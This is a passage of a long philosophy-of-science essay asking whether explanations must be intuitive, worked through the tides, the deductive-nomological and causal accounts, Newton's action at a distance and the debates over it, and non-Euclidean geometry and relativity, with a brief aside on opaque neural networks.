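# Must scientific explanations be intuitive? Rules, narratives and opaque machine-learning models

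## What the question asks

A scientific explanation answers "why?" and not only "what?". A field guide can describe a bird correctly in every detail without explaining how the species came to look that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses this example to distinguish explanation from description, and most philosophers accept the distinction. They disagree about what turns a true description into an explanation. Some people hold that an explanation must make sense to human intuition, or at least that someone must be able to tell it in ordinary language. Others hold that it is enough to derive the facts from correct rules, however strange the rules. The dispute is old, but it has recently extended to machine-learning models that predict well although nobody can follow how they work.

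### The tides, explained twice

Most coasts have two high tides and two low tides a day. One way to explain this starts from Newton's law of gravitation, on which the Moon's pull weakens with the square of the distance. Let *m* be the Moon's mass, *R* the distance between the centres of Earth and Moon, *r* the Earth's radius and *G* the gravitational constant. The Moon accelerates matter at the Earth's centre by Gm/R². It accelerates water on the near side slightly more and water on the far side slightly less. Since the Earth as a whole falls towards the Moon at the rate of its centre, only the difference between the local pull and the pull at the centre can deform the sea. Matsuda, Isaka and Boffin (2015), in *Confusion around the tidal force and the centrifugal force*, work out that difference for the two points in line with the Moon:

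near side: Gm/(R − r)² − Gm/R² ≈ +2Gmr/R³

far side: Gm/(R + r)² − Gm/R² ≈ −2Gmr/R³

The two results have the same size and opposite signs, if we ignore terms a few per cent as large. Relative to the Earth's centre, water on the near side accelerates towards the Moon and water on the far side accelerates away from it. This creates two bulges, and the Earth's rotation carries each coast through both.

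With the measured masses and distances, the derivation gives a tidal acceleration of about one ten-millionth of ordinary gravity. It also explains why the Moon dominates the tides even though the Sun attracts the Earth more than 177 times as strongly. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, points out in its teaching material that the tide-generating force falls off with the cube of the distance, and the Sun is much farther away.

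But the derivation does not give the tide in any actual harbour. Matsuda and colleagues calculate the tidal force and distinguish it from the tide, which also depends on the Earth's rotation, the pressure of the seawater, friction with the sea floor and the shape of the coast. The derivation also gives no reason why one mass should attract another across empty space, a gap that Newton acknowledged, as Jansson (2011) notes in *Explanation and Dependence*.

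NOAA's *What Causes Tides?* gives the same explanation as a story. The Moon's gravity pulls on the Earth. The land hardly moves, but water moves easily, so the sea bulges on the side facing the Moon. As the Earth turns, a stretch of coast passes into the bulge and has a high tide. This is easy to follow and repeat, and it makes clear what acts on what and in which order. NOAA then introduces the second high tide, on the side facing away from the Moon, and heads the next passage "Wait, What?" Explaining that tide requires subtracting the Moon's average pull on the whole Earth from its pull at each place, which repeats the derivation without the symbols. The story is enough by itself only when the facts match what a listener would have guessed. It also leaves out how large the effects are, and a listener who knew only that a pull causes the tides would expect the Sun to have a larger effect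 than the Moon.

Other plain-words versions give different causes. NOAA's *Gravity, Inertia, and the Two Bulges* describes gravity and inertia as counterbalancing each other. The physicist Matt Strassler, in *chapter 4 endnote 12*, an online note to a book, warns that websites which credit the bulges to the Earth's rotation are wrong, and that centrifugal force is a poor starting point. Matsuda and colleagues show where the centrifugal version goes wrong. The Earth and Moon circle a common centre of gravity that lies inside the Earth, so on the near side the centrifugal force points towards the Moon, and its strength varies from place to place. To get the right tides, one has to split that force into a constant part and a part symmetrical about the Earth's centre, and leave the second part out of the tidal force. Readers can check the algebra in a few lines, but they have little means of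 telling the good stories from the bad.

### What philosophers have meant by explanation

Modern discussion begins with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948). One of its examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass. Hempel and Oppenheim divide this account into particular conditions (a glass tube, mercury, hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat). Together these entail that the column will fall and then rise.

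They draw four requirements from such cases. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction needs. The premises must be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle. And the premises must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". It covers laws as well as events, since Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. On this view explanation and prediction share one form, and differ only in whether we already know the event has happened.

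The standard objection uses a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length is the height divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 17.3 metres. That explains the shadow. But the calculation also works backwards. If the shadow is 17.3 metres long and the Sun is at the same angle, it follows that the pole is 10 metres high. This deduction uses the same law, and its premises are true and testable, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high *because* its shadow is 17.3 metres long. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow and the shadow does not cause the pole. He also gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. This follows from the true generalisation that no man who takes the pills gets pregnant, but the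 pills have nothing to do with it.

So a derivation from laws can fail to explain. A separate question is whether an explanation needs a derivation at all. "My knee hit the desk and that tipped over the inkwell" seems to explain the spill without mentioning any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused", or something equivalent, tacitly claims that some law connects knocks with spills. Without that claim, he thought, the sentence would be "a mere sequential narrative" and would explain nothing.

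Causal accounts build on Salmon's diagnosis. Jansson quotes David Lewis's short version, that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". Salmon himself explains an event by tracing the physical processes that lead to it and those that constitute it. He counts a process as causal if it can carry a mark, as a moving baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow fails this test because a change to its shape vanishes unless someone keeps renewing it. Mechanistic accounts belong to the same family and explain what a whole does by the organised activity of its parts.

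It is difficult to say which causes matter. A billiard ball carries a smudge of chalk as reliably as it carries momentum, but only the momentum affects where the next ball goes. Michael Strevens counts only the influences that made a difference. In Jansson's example, an oncoming bus exerts a gravitational pull on the man it is about to hit, but the pull is not part of why he dies. Another problem is that no continuous process carries Newton's gravitational force from the Moon to the sea, so Salmon's account, taken literally, implies that Newton's theory explains nothing. Many philosophers have resisted that conclusion. Jansson counts the theory among the cases where we seem both to have an explanation and to lack one.

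A third approach, which Philip Kitcher developed furthest, identifies explanation with unification: deriving many phenomena by reusing a few patterns of argument. Kitcher replies to the flagpole example that we already explain the dimensions of artefacts, mountains, stars and organisms by how each originated and what has happened to it since. A second pattern that derived dimensions from shadows would add no new conclusions, and it could not replace the first, because many things cast no usable shadow. Barnes's objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Newtonian mechanics lets us derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as economically as the reverse, yet we do not ordinarily think that the future explains the present.

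None of these accounts requires an explanation to be intuitive. Hempel wrote that a derivation enables us to understand an event, but he meant that it shows the event was to be expected. Salmon's continuous processes come closest to what people find natural, but whether a process can carry a mark does not depend on anyone's sense of it. The flagpole example is weaker support for intuition than it may seem, because the backward derivation is no harder to follow than the forward one and fails because it does not follow the direction of causation.

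### Intuitive, intelligible, rule-like, narrative

An account is *intuitive* if it fits the expectations about objects, causes and purposes that people have without special training. It is *intelligible* if a trained person can use it and see roughly what follows from it without calculating exactly. This notion of intelligibility comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A *rule-like explanation* derives what happened from general principles or an explicit procedure, whether or not it feels natural. A *narrative explanation* uses ordinary language to present events as a connected sequence leading to the outcome.

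Whether an explanation is a rule or a narrative doesn't determine whether it is intuitive. Children find it obvious that light travels in straight lines and that things in its way cast shadows, which is a rule. The tidal formula is not intuitive, since hardly anyone expects a bulge on the side of the Earth facing away from the Moon, but physicists find it intelligible. They can see from the inverse cube of the distance that a Moon half as far away would exert eight times the tidal force and raise both bulges much higher.

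Narratives vary just as much. In Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, explains the tides by comparing the Mediterranean to the barges that bring fresh water to Venice. The water in a barge surges to the prow when the barge runs aground and piles up at the stern when it speeds up. He argues that the Earth's daily rotation alternately adds to and subtracts from its yearly motion around the Sun, so each sea basin speeds up and slows down, and its water sloshes. This explanation is intuitive to anyone who has carried a full basin, but it is wrong.

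Later, Salviati explains in a few sentences of ordinary language why the tides vary over the year. The reason has to do with the tilt of the Earth's axis, and he calls his explanation "the whole story". Sagredo, an intelligent and friendly listener, answers that he does not understand a thing, and Salviati has to draw a diagram.

### Three separate claims

The question of whether scientific explanations must be intuitive combines three claims. The *definition claim* is that an account no human finds intelligible is not an explanation. The *guarantee claim* is that every natural phenomenon has an explanation humans can understand. The *demand claim* is that people should insist on an explanation humans can understand before relying on a theory or model. The first is about the concept of explanation, the second about nature and what humans can understand, and the third about how people should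 act, so evidence for one may not support another.

A person can hold any of these claims without the other two. For example, a ship's pilot may steer every day by a computer program that forecasts an estuary's currents very well, using a calculation that no one can follow. The pilot may still refuse to call the calculation an explanation, and suspect that currents so tangled have no explanation a human could understand. This pilot accepts only the definition claim. The attitude is plausible because, according to LibreTexts' *Tide Prediction*, the theory of tides gives good approximations that are still not accurate enough for mariners, particularly in complex estuaries and bays, so forecasters work from local observations.

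A physicist who studies the same estuary may hold only the guarantee claim. This physicist is sure that a graspable explanation exists and that somebody will find it, but grants that the calculation already explains the currents, whether or not anyone can follow it, and sees no reason to keep ships in port in the meantime. An engineer designing a flood barrier might take the remaining position and refuse to rely on the program until colleagues can follow why it works, because a calculation tuned to the old channel may fail once someone dredges a new one. The engineer can still accept that the calculation is an explanation and that there may be no simpler one to find.

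People confuse the claims partly because the second follows from two premises that seem harmless. If every phenomenon has an explanation, and nothing counts as an explanation unless humans can grasp it, then every phenomenon has an explanation that humans can grasp. The second premise only settles how to use the word "explanation", though the conclusion seems to be a discovery about nature. Simplicio, the traditionalist in Galileo's dialogue, rejects the conclusion, arguing that God could have moved the seas in many ways "unthinkable to our minds".

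Galileo's conduct comes closer to the demand claim. Kepler had written in 1609 that the Moon's attraction reaches the Earth and stirs its waters. As PBS's *Galileo's Big Mistake* recounts, Kepler could offer no scientific account of how this influence worked, and Galileo found it impossible to believe. In the dialogue, Salviati classes it among "occult properties". The Moon does cause the tides, so Galileo's demand led him to reject the right explanation. Still, the demand was not foolish, because Kepler had no law from which anyone could calculate a tide, and Salviati had an observation that counted against lunar theories: the Moon passes over the whole Mediterranean, but the water rises noticeably only at the eastern end and at Venice.

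### What a neural network is

Tide tables are a small-scale example of predictions made from numbers that a computer has fitted to data. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?* describes the forecast for a harbour as an average water level plus the sum of 37 cosine curves, one for each of the main cycles in the motions of Earth, Moon and Sun. The speed of each curve is known from astronomy, but its height and timing are fitted to the harbour's own record, with at least 30 days of readings and preferably a year or more. Nobody calculates these fitted numbers from the shape of the coast, although the coast affects them, but each curve still has a physical meaning. The one labelled M2, for instance, peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes and represents the direct pull of the Moon.

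A neural network is likewise a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a computer fits to data. The input, perhaps an image or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by parameters called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on until the last layer produces the output, such as a label, a forecast or the next word. Training usually begins with random weights. The computer compares the network's output with the right answer for examples in the data, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this many times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Large networks have billions of weights, and no one assigns any of them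 a meaning in advance, the way astronomers can for M2.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know every weight in a neural network exactly, can compute its output for any input, and can alter it at any point, yet typically do not know how it performs its task. This is usually called *opacity*. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to overcome opacity by using a network's internal activity to recover the algorithms it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this project is intractable unless humans can understand the algorithms behind a network's success on new data. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture. It is the guarantee claim restricted to neural networks.

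## Action at a distance: a successful theory its author found inconceivable

Newton's account of the tides did not explain why the Moon should pull on anything across some 380,000 kilometres of empty space. This troubled readers of the *Principia*, the 1687 book in which he published the law, more than it troubles most people now. They already had a standard for what could count as a cause, and it ruled out *action at a distance*, in which one body affects another with nothing in between to carry the effect.

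### Causes that touch

The standard came from René Descartes. In *The World*, which he finished in 1633, he proposed that pieces of matter affect each other only by touching and pushing. Michael Strevens describes the system in *Explanatory Ore*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine*. Descartes held that tiny invisible particles fill the seemingly empty space around the planets and revolve around the Sun, carrying the planets along as a whirlpool carries corks. He supposed that every star sits at the centre of its own whirlpool, or vortex.

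Descartes thought that falling needs a push too. In his account, everything near the Earth tends to fly away from it, and air does so more strongly than rock or flesh because its particles are more agitated. If you step off a wall, the air below rushes up past you and forces you down into the space it has left. Strevens compares this to a crowd trying to escape a fire, in which stronger people elbow past you and keep you where you are.

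Descartes thought he could establish all of this by argument. He reasoned that space is extended and nothingness cannot have extension, so there is no empty space. Because matter fills all space, he held, a body can change course only if neighbouring matter pushes it. For him, an account of gravity that did not identify these pushes was not an explanation, and so was not worth comparing with observations. This is a strict form of the definition claim, in which "intelligible" means "works by contact".

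### The inverse-square law and the Moon

Newton's law describes two bodies of mass M and m whose centres are a distance r apart. They attract each other with the force

F = GMm/r²

Dividing by m gives the second body's acceleration, GM/r². This does not depend on the body's own mass, so a stone and the Moon would accelerate towards the Earth at the same rate if they were equally far from it. At twice the distance, the acceleration is a quarter as great.

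That makes it possible to test whether the force that brings down a stone also holds the Moon in its orbit. A stone at the Earth's surface is one Earth radius from the Earth's centre, and the Moon is about 60 radii away. If the law is right, the Moon's acceleration should be 1/60², or 1/3600, of the stone's:

predicted by the law: 9.8 m/s² ÷ 3600 ≈ 0.00272 m/s²

The Moon's orbit gives a second value without using the law at all. A body that goes round a circle of radius r in a time T keeps changing direction, and this amounts to an acceleration towards the centre of 4π²r/T². Sixty Earth radii is about 382,000 kilometres, and the Moon goes round in 27.3 days, or 2.36 million seconds:

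calculated from the orbit: 4π² × 382,000,000 m ÷ (2,360,000 s)² ≈ 0.00271 m/s²

The values differ by less than one per cent. The test is also demanding, because the prediction would be 60 times too large if gravity weakened in simple proportion to distance, and 60 times too small if it weakened with the cube of distance. Newton compared distances fallen. In one minute the Moon drops about 4.9 metres from a straight path, which is how far a stone falls in one second.

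Nothing in this calculation depends on what lies between the Earth and the Moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* traces much of Newton's success to his treatment of forces as quantities to measure. This let him argue that the same force acts on the planets and on falling objects without first settling how it works.

The *'General Scholium' from the Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, a closing note that Newton added to the second edition in 1713, opens with similar arithmetic against the vortices. Each planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so it moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. For a fluid to carry it this way, the time each layer takes to go round would have to grow with the square of its distance from the Sun. But from one planet to the next, the time grows only with the power 3/2. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the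 Earth is and takes about 12 years to go round, while the square would give 27. The moons of Jupiter and Saturn need small vortices of their own, and for those to float undisturbed in the large one, all parts of the large one would have to go round in the same time. A single fluid cannot meet all three requirements. Comets are a further problem, because they cross the heavens in every direction, through the fluid that should carry them along.

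### The objections of Huygens and Leibniz

The theory's best critics did not dispute these numbers. The Dutch mathematician and physicist Christiaan Huygens nevertheless called the principle of attraction an "absurdity", as Noam Chomsky recalls in *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009). Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote to Newton in 1693 to praise his "astonishing discovery" that attraction towards the Sun yields the planets' elliptical orbits, but he insisted in the same letter that the motion of some fluid must cause those orbits.

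According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz's argument starts from the premise that bodies change their motion only when other bodies strike them. Whatever we attribute to a body must therefore make sense in terms of shape, size, motion and solidity. If gravity works by some undiscovered mechanism of this kind, Newton's theory is true but incomplete, and Leibniz did not object to it. If instead attraction is a basic property of matter with no mechanism behind it, then it is an "occult quality", a hidden power of the sort that the new science had just rejected, and not even God could explain it. Keeping the planets in their orbits would in that case take a "perpetual miracle".

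Newton answered that a fluid would disturb the planets more than it would guide them. But he added that he would be "far from objecting" if someone explained gravity by a "subtle matter" that left the planets and comets undisturbed. In 1712 he drafted a reply to the charge of occult qualities, but he never published it. In the draft he pointed out that mechanical explanations rely on the hardness, extension and inertia of bodies, and that nobody called these properties miracles even though nobody had explained them mechanically.

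This is a good reply because it shows that explanations by contact also stop at something unexplained, but it does not settle the matter. Leibniz could say that they stop in the right place, because extension and solidity are clear in themselves and attraction is not. The disagreement then depends on whether some properties are clear in themselves, and how anyone could tell.

John Locke responded differently. In the first edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he had written that bodies operate "by impulse and nothing else". After the *Principia* he told a critic, Bishop Stillingfleet, that it was presumptuous to limit God's power by his own "narrow conceptions", and he promised to correct the passage. He accepted attraction because the evidence was good, though he did not claim to find it any easier to conceive. Anyone who holds the demand claim has to say that Locke should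 have waited until he could conceive of attraction before accepting it.

### What Newton wrote about the cause

Newton admitted the gap, most famously to Richard Bentley, a theologian who wanted to use the *Principia* in published lectures against atheism. In a letter of 17 January 1693, transcribed by the Newton Project, Newton asks Bentley not to attribute to him the notion that gravity is "essential & inherent to matter", since its cause "is what I do not pretend to know".

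Newton returned to the subject on 25 February, in *Original letter from Isaac Newton to Richard Bentley*. He called it inconceivable that "inanimate brute matter" should affect other matter without contact, unless something immaterial mediates. The idea that gravity is "innate inherent & essential to matter", so that one body can act on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force, was to him "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He wrote that gravity must be caused by "an agent" acting constantly according to certain laws, but he left his readers to decide whether that agent is material or immaterial.

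In this passage, Newton calls it absurd that matter should attract *by its own nature* and *without the mediation of anything else*. People often overlook these conditions and quote the middle of the passage as a flat rejection of action at a distance. Newton is confident that gravity follows laws, but much less confident about what produces it. The beginning and end of the passage also fit together awkwardly, since the mediator at the beginning is "not material" but the agent at the end may be material.

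Later in the same letter, Newton answers Bentley's argument that an infinite number is a contradiction. He replies that a contradiction in terms shows only that someone is speaking improperly. "Silver inkhorn" and "iron whetstone" are absurd phrases, he writes, yet such things exist. So he did not think that whatever sounds absurd must be impossible, and he presumably took the absurdity of unaided attraction to be more than a matter of words.

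Twenty years later, in the General Scholium, Newton writes more calmly that he has "explain'd" the motions of the heavens and the sea by the power of gravity, but has "not yet assign'd the cause of this power". He thus uses "explain" for what the law already does and treats finding the cause as further work. Any cause, he adds, must reach the centres of the Sun and planets without losing strength, weaken with the square of the distance, and act in proportion to the quantity of matter in a body. The last requirement counts against a cause that works by pushing, because the push of the wind on a ship depends on the area of its sails, whereas gravity acts on all the matter in the ship, including the cargo in the hold.

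Newton then writes, "I frame no hypothesis". He excludes hypotheses from experimental philosophy, "whether of occult qualities or mechanical", which excludes both Descartes's whirlpools and a basic power of attraction as hypotheses. He writes that "to us it is enough" that gravity exists, acts according to the laws he has given, and accounts for the motions of the heavens "and of our sea".

Newton kept speculating about the cause of gravity. In a query he added to his *Opticks* in 1717, he suggested that a very thin ether, denser far from the Sun and planets than inside them, might press bodies towards each other. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* proposes that this is consistent with his famous line "I feign no hypotheses" because a philosopher may suggest a hypothesis but may not treat it as established.

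### Did Newton believe in action at a distance?

Historians have drawn opposite conclusions from these texts. *Newton on Action at a Distance* (Ducheyne, 2014) surveys the debate and adds to it. Andrew Janiak argues that Newton rejected action at a distance because he held that a substance cannot act where it is not. On Janiak's reading, God is present everywhere, so if God is the medium of gravity, every action of gravity is local. Hylarie Kochiras objects that Newton looked for a created cause that God would work through, not for God's direct action.

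John Henry (2007) argues in *Isaac Newton y el problema de la acción a distancia* that Newton accepted action at a distance. He points to the *Opticks*, where Newton asks whether bodies act on light at a distance and bend its rays, and whether the small particles of bodies have powers to act on each other at a distance. On Henry's reading, Newton's letter to Bentley rejects only the view, which Newton associates with Epicurus, that matter attracts by its own nature. That view would help atheists, since matter that moves itself has less need of God. But an omnipotent God could have given matter the power to attract across a void.

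Ducheyne takes a position between these two. He thinks Newton used the phrase "action at a distance" in two senses. In the robust sense, nothing lies between the bodies, material or immaterial, and Newton always rejected this because it would make matter active by itself. In the weaker sense, something immaterial carries the effect instead of matter. Ducheyne counts 30 uses of the phrase in the *Opticks* and its drafts and argues that all of them fit the weaker sense. In one draft Newton writes that electric bodies "could not act at a distance without a spirit reaching to that distance".

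Henry's view is hard to reconcile with that draft, at least for electricity. But it is only a draft, and in print Newton wrote only that attraction might come about by impulse or by some means unknown to him. Ducheyne has also changed his mind since *Newton on action at a distance and the cause of gravity* (Ducheyne, 2011), which argued that Newton rejected action at a distance between large bodies but accepted it between the particles of the ether, which repel each other across small gaps. The paper also documents that in December 1691 the mathematician David Gregory noted that Newton and Halley laughed at Nicolas Fatio de Duillier's attempt to explain gravity by collisions with tiny particles. Yet in March 1694 Fatio reported that Newton was still undecided between that explanation and an immaterial one. Newton therefore probably meant it when he told Bentley that the question was open.

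Newton found it inconceivable that matter could attract other matter unaided, though he may not have found every form of action at a distance inconceivable. He published his law of gravitation without being able to name what aided the attraction.

### Three readings of the episode

Strevens thinks Newton changed what scientists ask of an explanation. He starts from the premise that scientists can make progress together only if they agree on what can explain what. Philosophy had not produced this agreement. Aristotle explained falling by the natural motion of heavy matter towards the centre of the universe, and Descartes by pushes, and each would have found the other's account empty. No experiment could have decided between them, because they disagreed about what an experiment could show. With "it is enough", Newton offered a rule that everyone could apply. Under this rule, a theory explains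 whatever follows from its causal principles and background facts such as the Moon's distance. Strevens calls this *shallow explanation*, because nobody has to know how the principles work or show that they make philosophical sense. The explanation of the Moon's orbit would stand whether gravity turned out to be a push or true action at a distance.

The rule is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on what counts as a cause. Strevens does not allow every derivation, since he requires a scientific theory to provide a causal story. This requirement excludes the people he imagines who think that a theory explains an event if the two rhyme. But Leibniz would have said that attraction without contact is not a causal story either. Strevens can answer that a principle qualifies if it states what brings about what and has consequences that people can check. That answer is reasonable, but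 anyone who adopts it has already rejected Leibniz's view of causes.

Chomsky tells the same history as a retreat. He regards the contact rule as a scholarly version of common sense, and common sense as largely genetically determined. For Galileo and his successors, understanding something meant having a mechanical model of it, a device that an artisan could build. Chomsky notes that Galileo rejected older theories of the tides partly because nobody could reproduce them with such a device. Newton showed that the world is not a machine of this kind, and scientists gradually gave up hope of an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories. Chomsky quotes David Hume's judgement that Newton restored nature's ultimate secrets to an obscurity in which they "ever will remain", and is inclined to read it as a conjecture about permanent limits on human cognition.

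"Intelligible" has two meanings here. Chomsky calls the world intelligible if it works the way common sense expects, which is closer to *intuitive* as defined earlier. A theory is intelligible if people can grasp and use it. Physicists still had theories they could grasp and use, but the world those theories described was no longer intuitive. This was a loss of understanding only if real understanding of nature requires a mechanical model. Newton's critics accepted that premise, and Chomsky, following the historian Ernan McMullin, thinks Newton did too. Chomsky does not think physicists should return to that standard, because he holds that the limits of what people can conceive are facts about people, not about the world.

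Jansson offers a different reading, on which explanation by laws is genuine but a causal account of gravity is still missing. This assumes that a law can explain the Moon's motion before anyone knows how the Earth affects the Moon. Her reading fits the General Scholium well, where Newton writes that he has explained the phenomena but has not found the cause. It also accounts for the sense that Newton's theory both explains and fails to explain, because the theory answers why the Moon moves as it does but not how the Earth affects it.

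The view that laws explain by themselves faces the flagpole problem. An astronomer who knows the value of G can run the Moon test backwards and calculate the Earth's mass from the Moon's orbit, but the orbit doesn't explain why the Earth has that mass. Something has to rule out the backward derivation as an explanation, and the obvious candidate is causation, which Newton's theory was supposed to lack. One way out is to separate a thin causal claim, which states what produces what, from a full one, which also states how. In the *Principia* a force is an *action* on a body that changes its motion, so Newton's theory already includes the thin claim that masses produce accelerations and not the reverse, but not the full one. If the thin claim is enough to give the explanation a direction, Jansson's and Strevens's views are fairly close. Strevens calls Newton's principles causal because they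 make the thin claim, while Jansson is still looking for an account of how masses produce accelerations.

All three readings count against Descartes's version of the definition claim, since none of them requires an explanation to involve contact. They differ over what Newton's contemporaries gave up. Strevens thinks it was a philosophical test that had mostly produced stalemate, Chomsky thinks it was an ambition, and Jansson thinks they need not have given up anything permanently.

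Strevens's account makes the change look quicker than it was. Chomsky cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who found that Newton's physics took 40 years to firmly displace Descartes's even in British universities, and that some of the best eighteenth-century physicists kept looking for a mechanical explanation of gravity. They could do this while calculating with Newton's law, which suggests that shallow explanation spread first as a working practice and only later as a view about what explanations are.

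### How contact became the puzzling case

Within a century the intuition had reversed, at least among philosophers. Strevens reports that Immanuel Kant, writing in 1786, could not comprehend how bodies could act on each other except by forces reaching across space. The argument is that when two balls collide, something must stop them from passing through each other. A repulsive force of very short range would do it, but then the balls never quite touch. On this view every push acts across a small distance, and contact is what needs explaining. Henry describes the period as an interval between two long prohibitions of action at a distance, when most natural philosophers readily accepted it.

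Kant's view counts against Leibniz's claim that contact is clear in itself to anyone who reflects on it, since Kant reflected on it and came to the opposite view. It is weaker evidence against Chomsky's claim that the expectation of contact is largely inborn, because Kant had grown up with a theory that astronomers had used successfully for decades. An untrained person in 1786 may have found attraction across a void as strange as Huygens had. This evidence shows only a change in what educated people found intelligible.

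Kuhn used the same history to argue that attraction had simply replaced contact as the standard of explanation. Strevens replies that Newton never required explanations to invoke attraction at a distance. The wording of the General Scholium supports Strevens, though Kant's view shows how easily people turn a successful theory into a new test of what makes sense.

### Did field theory prove the critics right?

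Physicists no longer believe that gravity acts at a distance, as a defender of Huygens and Leibniz can fairly point out. In the nineteenth century Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell described electricity and magnetism using *fields*, quantities with a value at every point of space. The field at each point changes according to the field and matter right there, and a disturbance spreads from point to neighbouring point at the speed of light. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity did the same for gravity. Matter and energy curve space and time where they are, the curvature at each place is related to the curvature next to it, and a falling body follows the straightest path through the region it is in.

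The delay is essential. Mathematicians had long since rewritten Newton's law as a field equation, but in that version the field changes everywhere at once when a mass moves. In Einstein's theory the change takes time to arrive. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away, and gamma rays from the same event arrived 1.7 seconds later. Such a small gap over that distance means that gravity and light travel at almost exactly the same speed.

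The critics were right that Newton's law was not the final theory of gravity and that something carries gravity from place to place. On Janiak's or Ducheyne's reading, Newton agreed with them about the second point. The theory of gravity is again local in this sense, although quantum experiments have since raised doubts about whether all of nature is local.

But Descartes and Leibniz asked for more than local action. They wanted bodies with shape, size and solidity that push each other, and physicists have not found such bodies. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to supply them by treating light as a wave in a material ether, but after Einstein's work of 1905 most physicists abandoned the ether and kept the equations. Gravitational waves cross a vacuum, and the curvature of space and time is not a solid body that can be pushed. By Leibniz's own test, it would probably be another occult quality.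 Even ordinary contact does not work as he assumed. Electric forces and a quantum rule that keeps electrons out of each other's states stop a hand from going through a table, which is closer to what Kant suspected than to what Descartes thought obvious.

The objection also leaves out how physicists arrived at the local theory. Discomfort with instantaneous attraction did give them a reason to keep looking, since Einstein wanted a theory of gravity that agreed with his finding that no signal travels faster than light. Meanwhile, astronomers went on using Newton's law. In 1846 they found Neptune within about a degree of where calculations from that law had placed it. They also used the law to calculate how far the other planets' pulls should turn Mercury's orbit, and could account for all but 43 of roughly 575 arcseconds a century. Einstein's theory accounted for the remaining 43. Astronomers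 could find that discrepancy only by first calculating with Newton's law, which they did decades before anyone could say what carried the force.

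## Axioms that contradict intuition: geometry, relativity and quantum theory

Newton's critics could accept all the numerical results in the *Principia* and still hope that someone would find a mechanism behind gravity. A similar compromise is harder when the strange part of a theory is an axiom, because the rest of the theory follows from it. Non-Euclidean geometry, relativity and quantum theory each drop an assumption that most people would never have thought to question, and the replacement can seem wrong even before anyone works out its consequences.

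### A triangle with three right angles

Around 300 BC, Euclid built his geometry on five postulates. Four are short, such as the one that lets us draw a straight line between any two points. Under the fifth, if a line crosses two others and the inner angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, the two lines meet on that side if extended far enough. Given Euclid's other assumptions, this is equivalent to the claim that exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any point not on the line.

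Few people doubt Euclid's parallel postulate when they look at a drawing. But it concerns lines of unlimited length, which nobody can draw, and mathematicians spent about two thousand years trying to derive it from the other postulates. In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri assumed that it was false and looked for a contradiction. He derived a long series of theorems but no real contradiction, and finally rejected the assumption as "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". A century later Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently accepted such theorems as a new geometry, in which many parallels to a line pass through a point outside it. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami built a model of this geometry out of Euclidean objects, so it can contain a contradiction only if Euclid's geometry does too.

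It is easier to picture a geometry with no parallels at all, because a globe has one. The straightest lines on a globe are great circles, such as the equator and the meridians, and a ship that never steers left or right follows one. Any two of them meet. Suppose you travel from the North Pole down a meridian to the equator, turn 90 degrees, follow the equator a quarter of the way round, turn 90 degrees again and return to the pole. You arrive at a right angle to the path on which you left, so your triangle has three right angles, and they add up to 270 degrees instead of 180. For any triangle with angles A, B and C (in radians) on a sphere of radius R,

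A + B + C − π = area/R²

Here the left side is π/2, so the area is πR²/2, one eighth of the sphere's surface. In a triangle on the Earth's surface with sides of one kilometre, the sum of the angles exceeds 180 degrees by only about two thousandths of an arcsecond. People who had only handled small triangles would find Euclid's rule obvious whether they lived on a plane or on a sphere.

In Einstein's general theory of relativity, space near the Sun is slightly non-Euclidean without bending into anything. Great circles on a globe do bend through the space around it, so it is fair to object that they are not really straight. They also close up on themselves, which breaks another of Euclid's assumptions. General relativity predicts that starlight grazing the Sun turns by 1.75 arcseconds, about half of which comes from the curvature of space. Astronomers first measured the effect during an eclipse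 in 1919, and later radio measurements agree with the prediction to better than one part in a thousand.

### Speeds that do not add

Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity starts from two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a constant speed in a straight line, and light crosses empty space at the same speed *c*, about 300,000 kilometres per second, however fast its source is moving. Each postulate seems plausible alone, but together they imply that someone who chases a beam of light at half the speed of light still measures it pulling away at *c*, rather than half of *c*.

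Ordinarily we add speeds. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going at 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the ground. In relativity, the combined speed *w* of two motions *u* and *v* in the same direction is

w = (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²)

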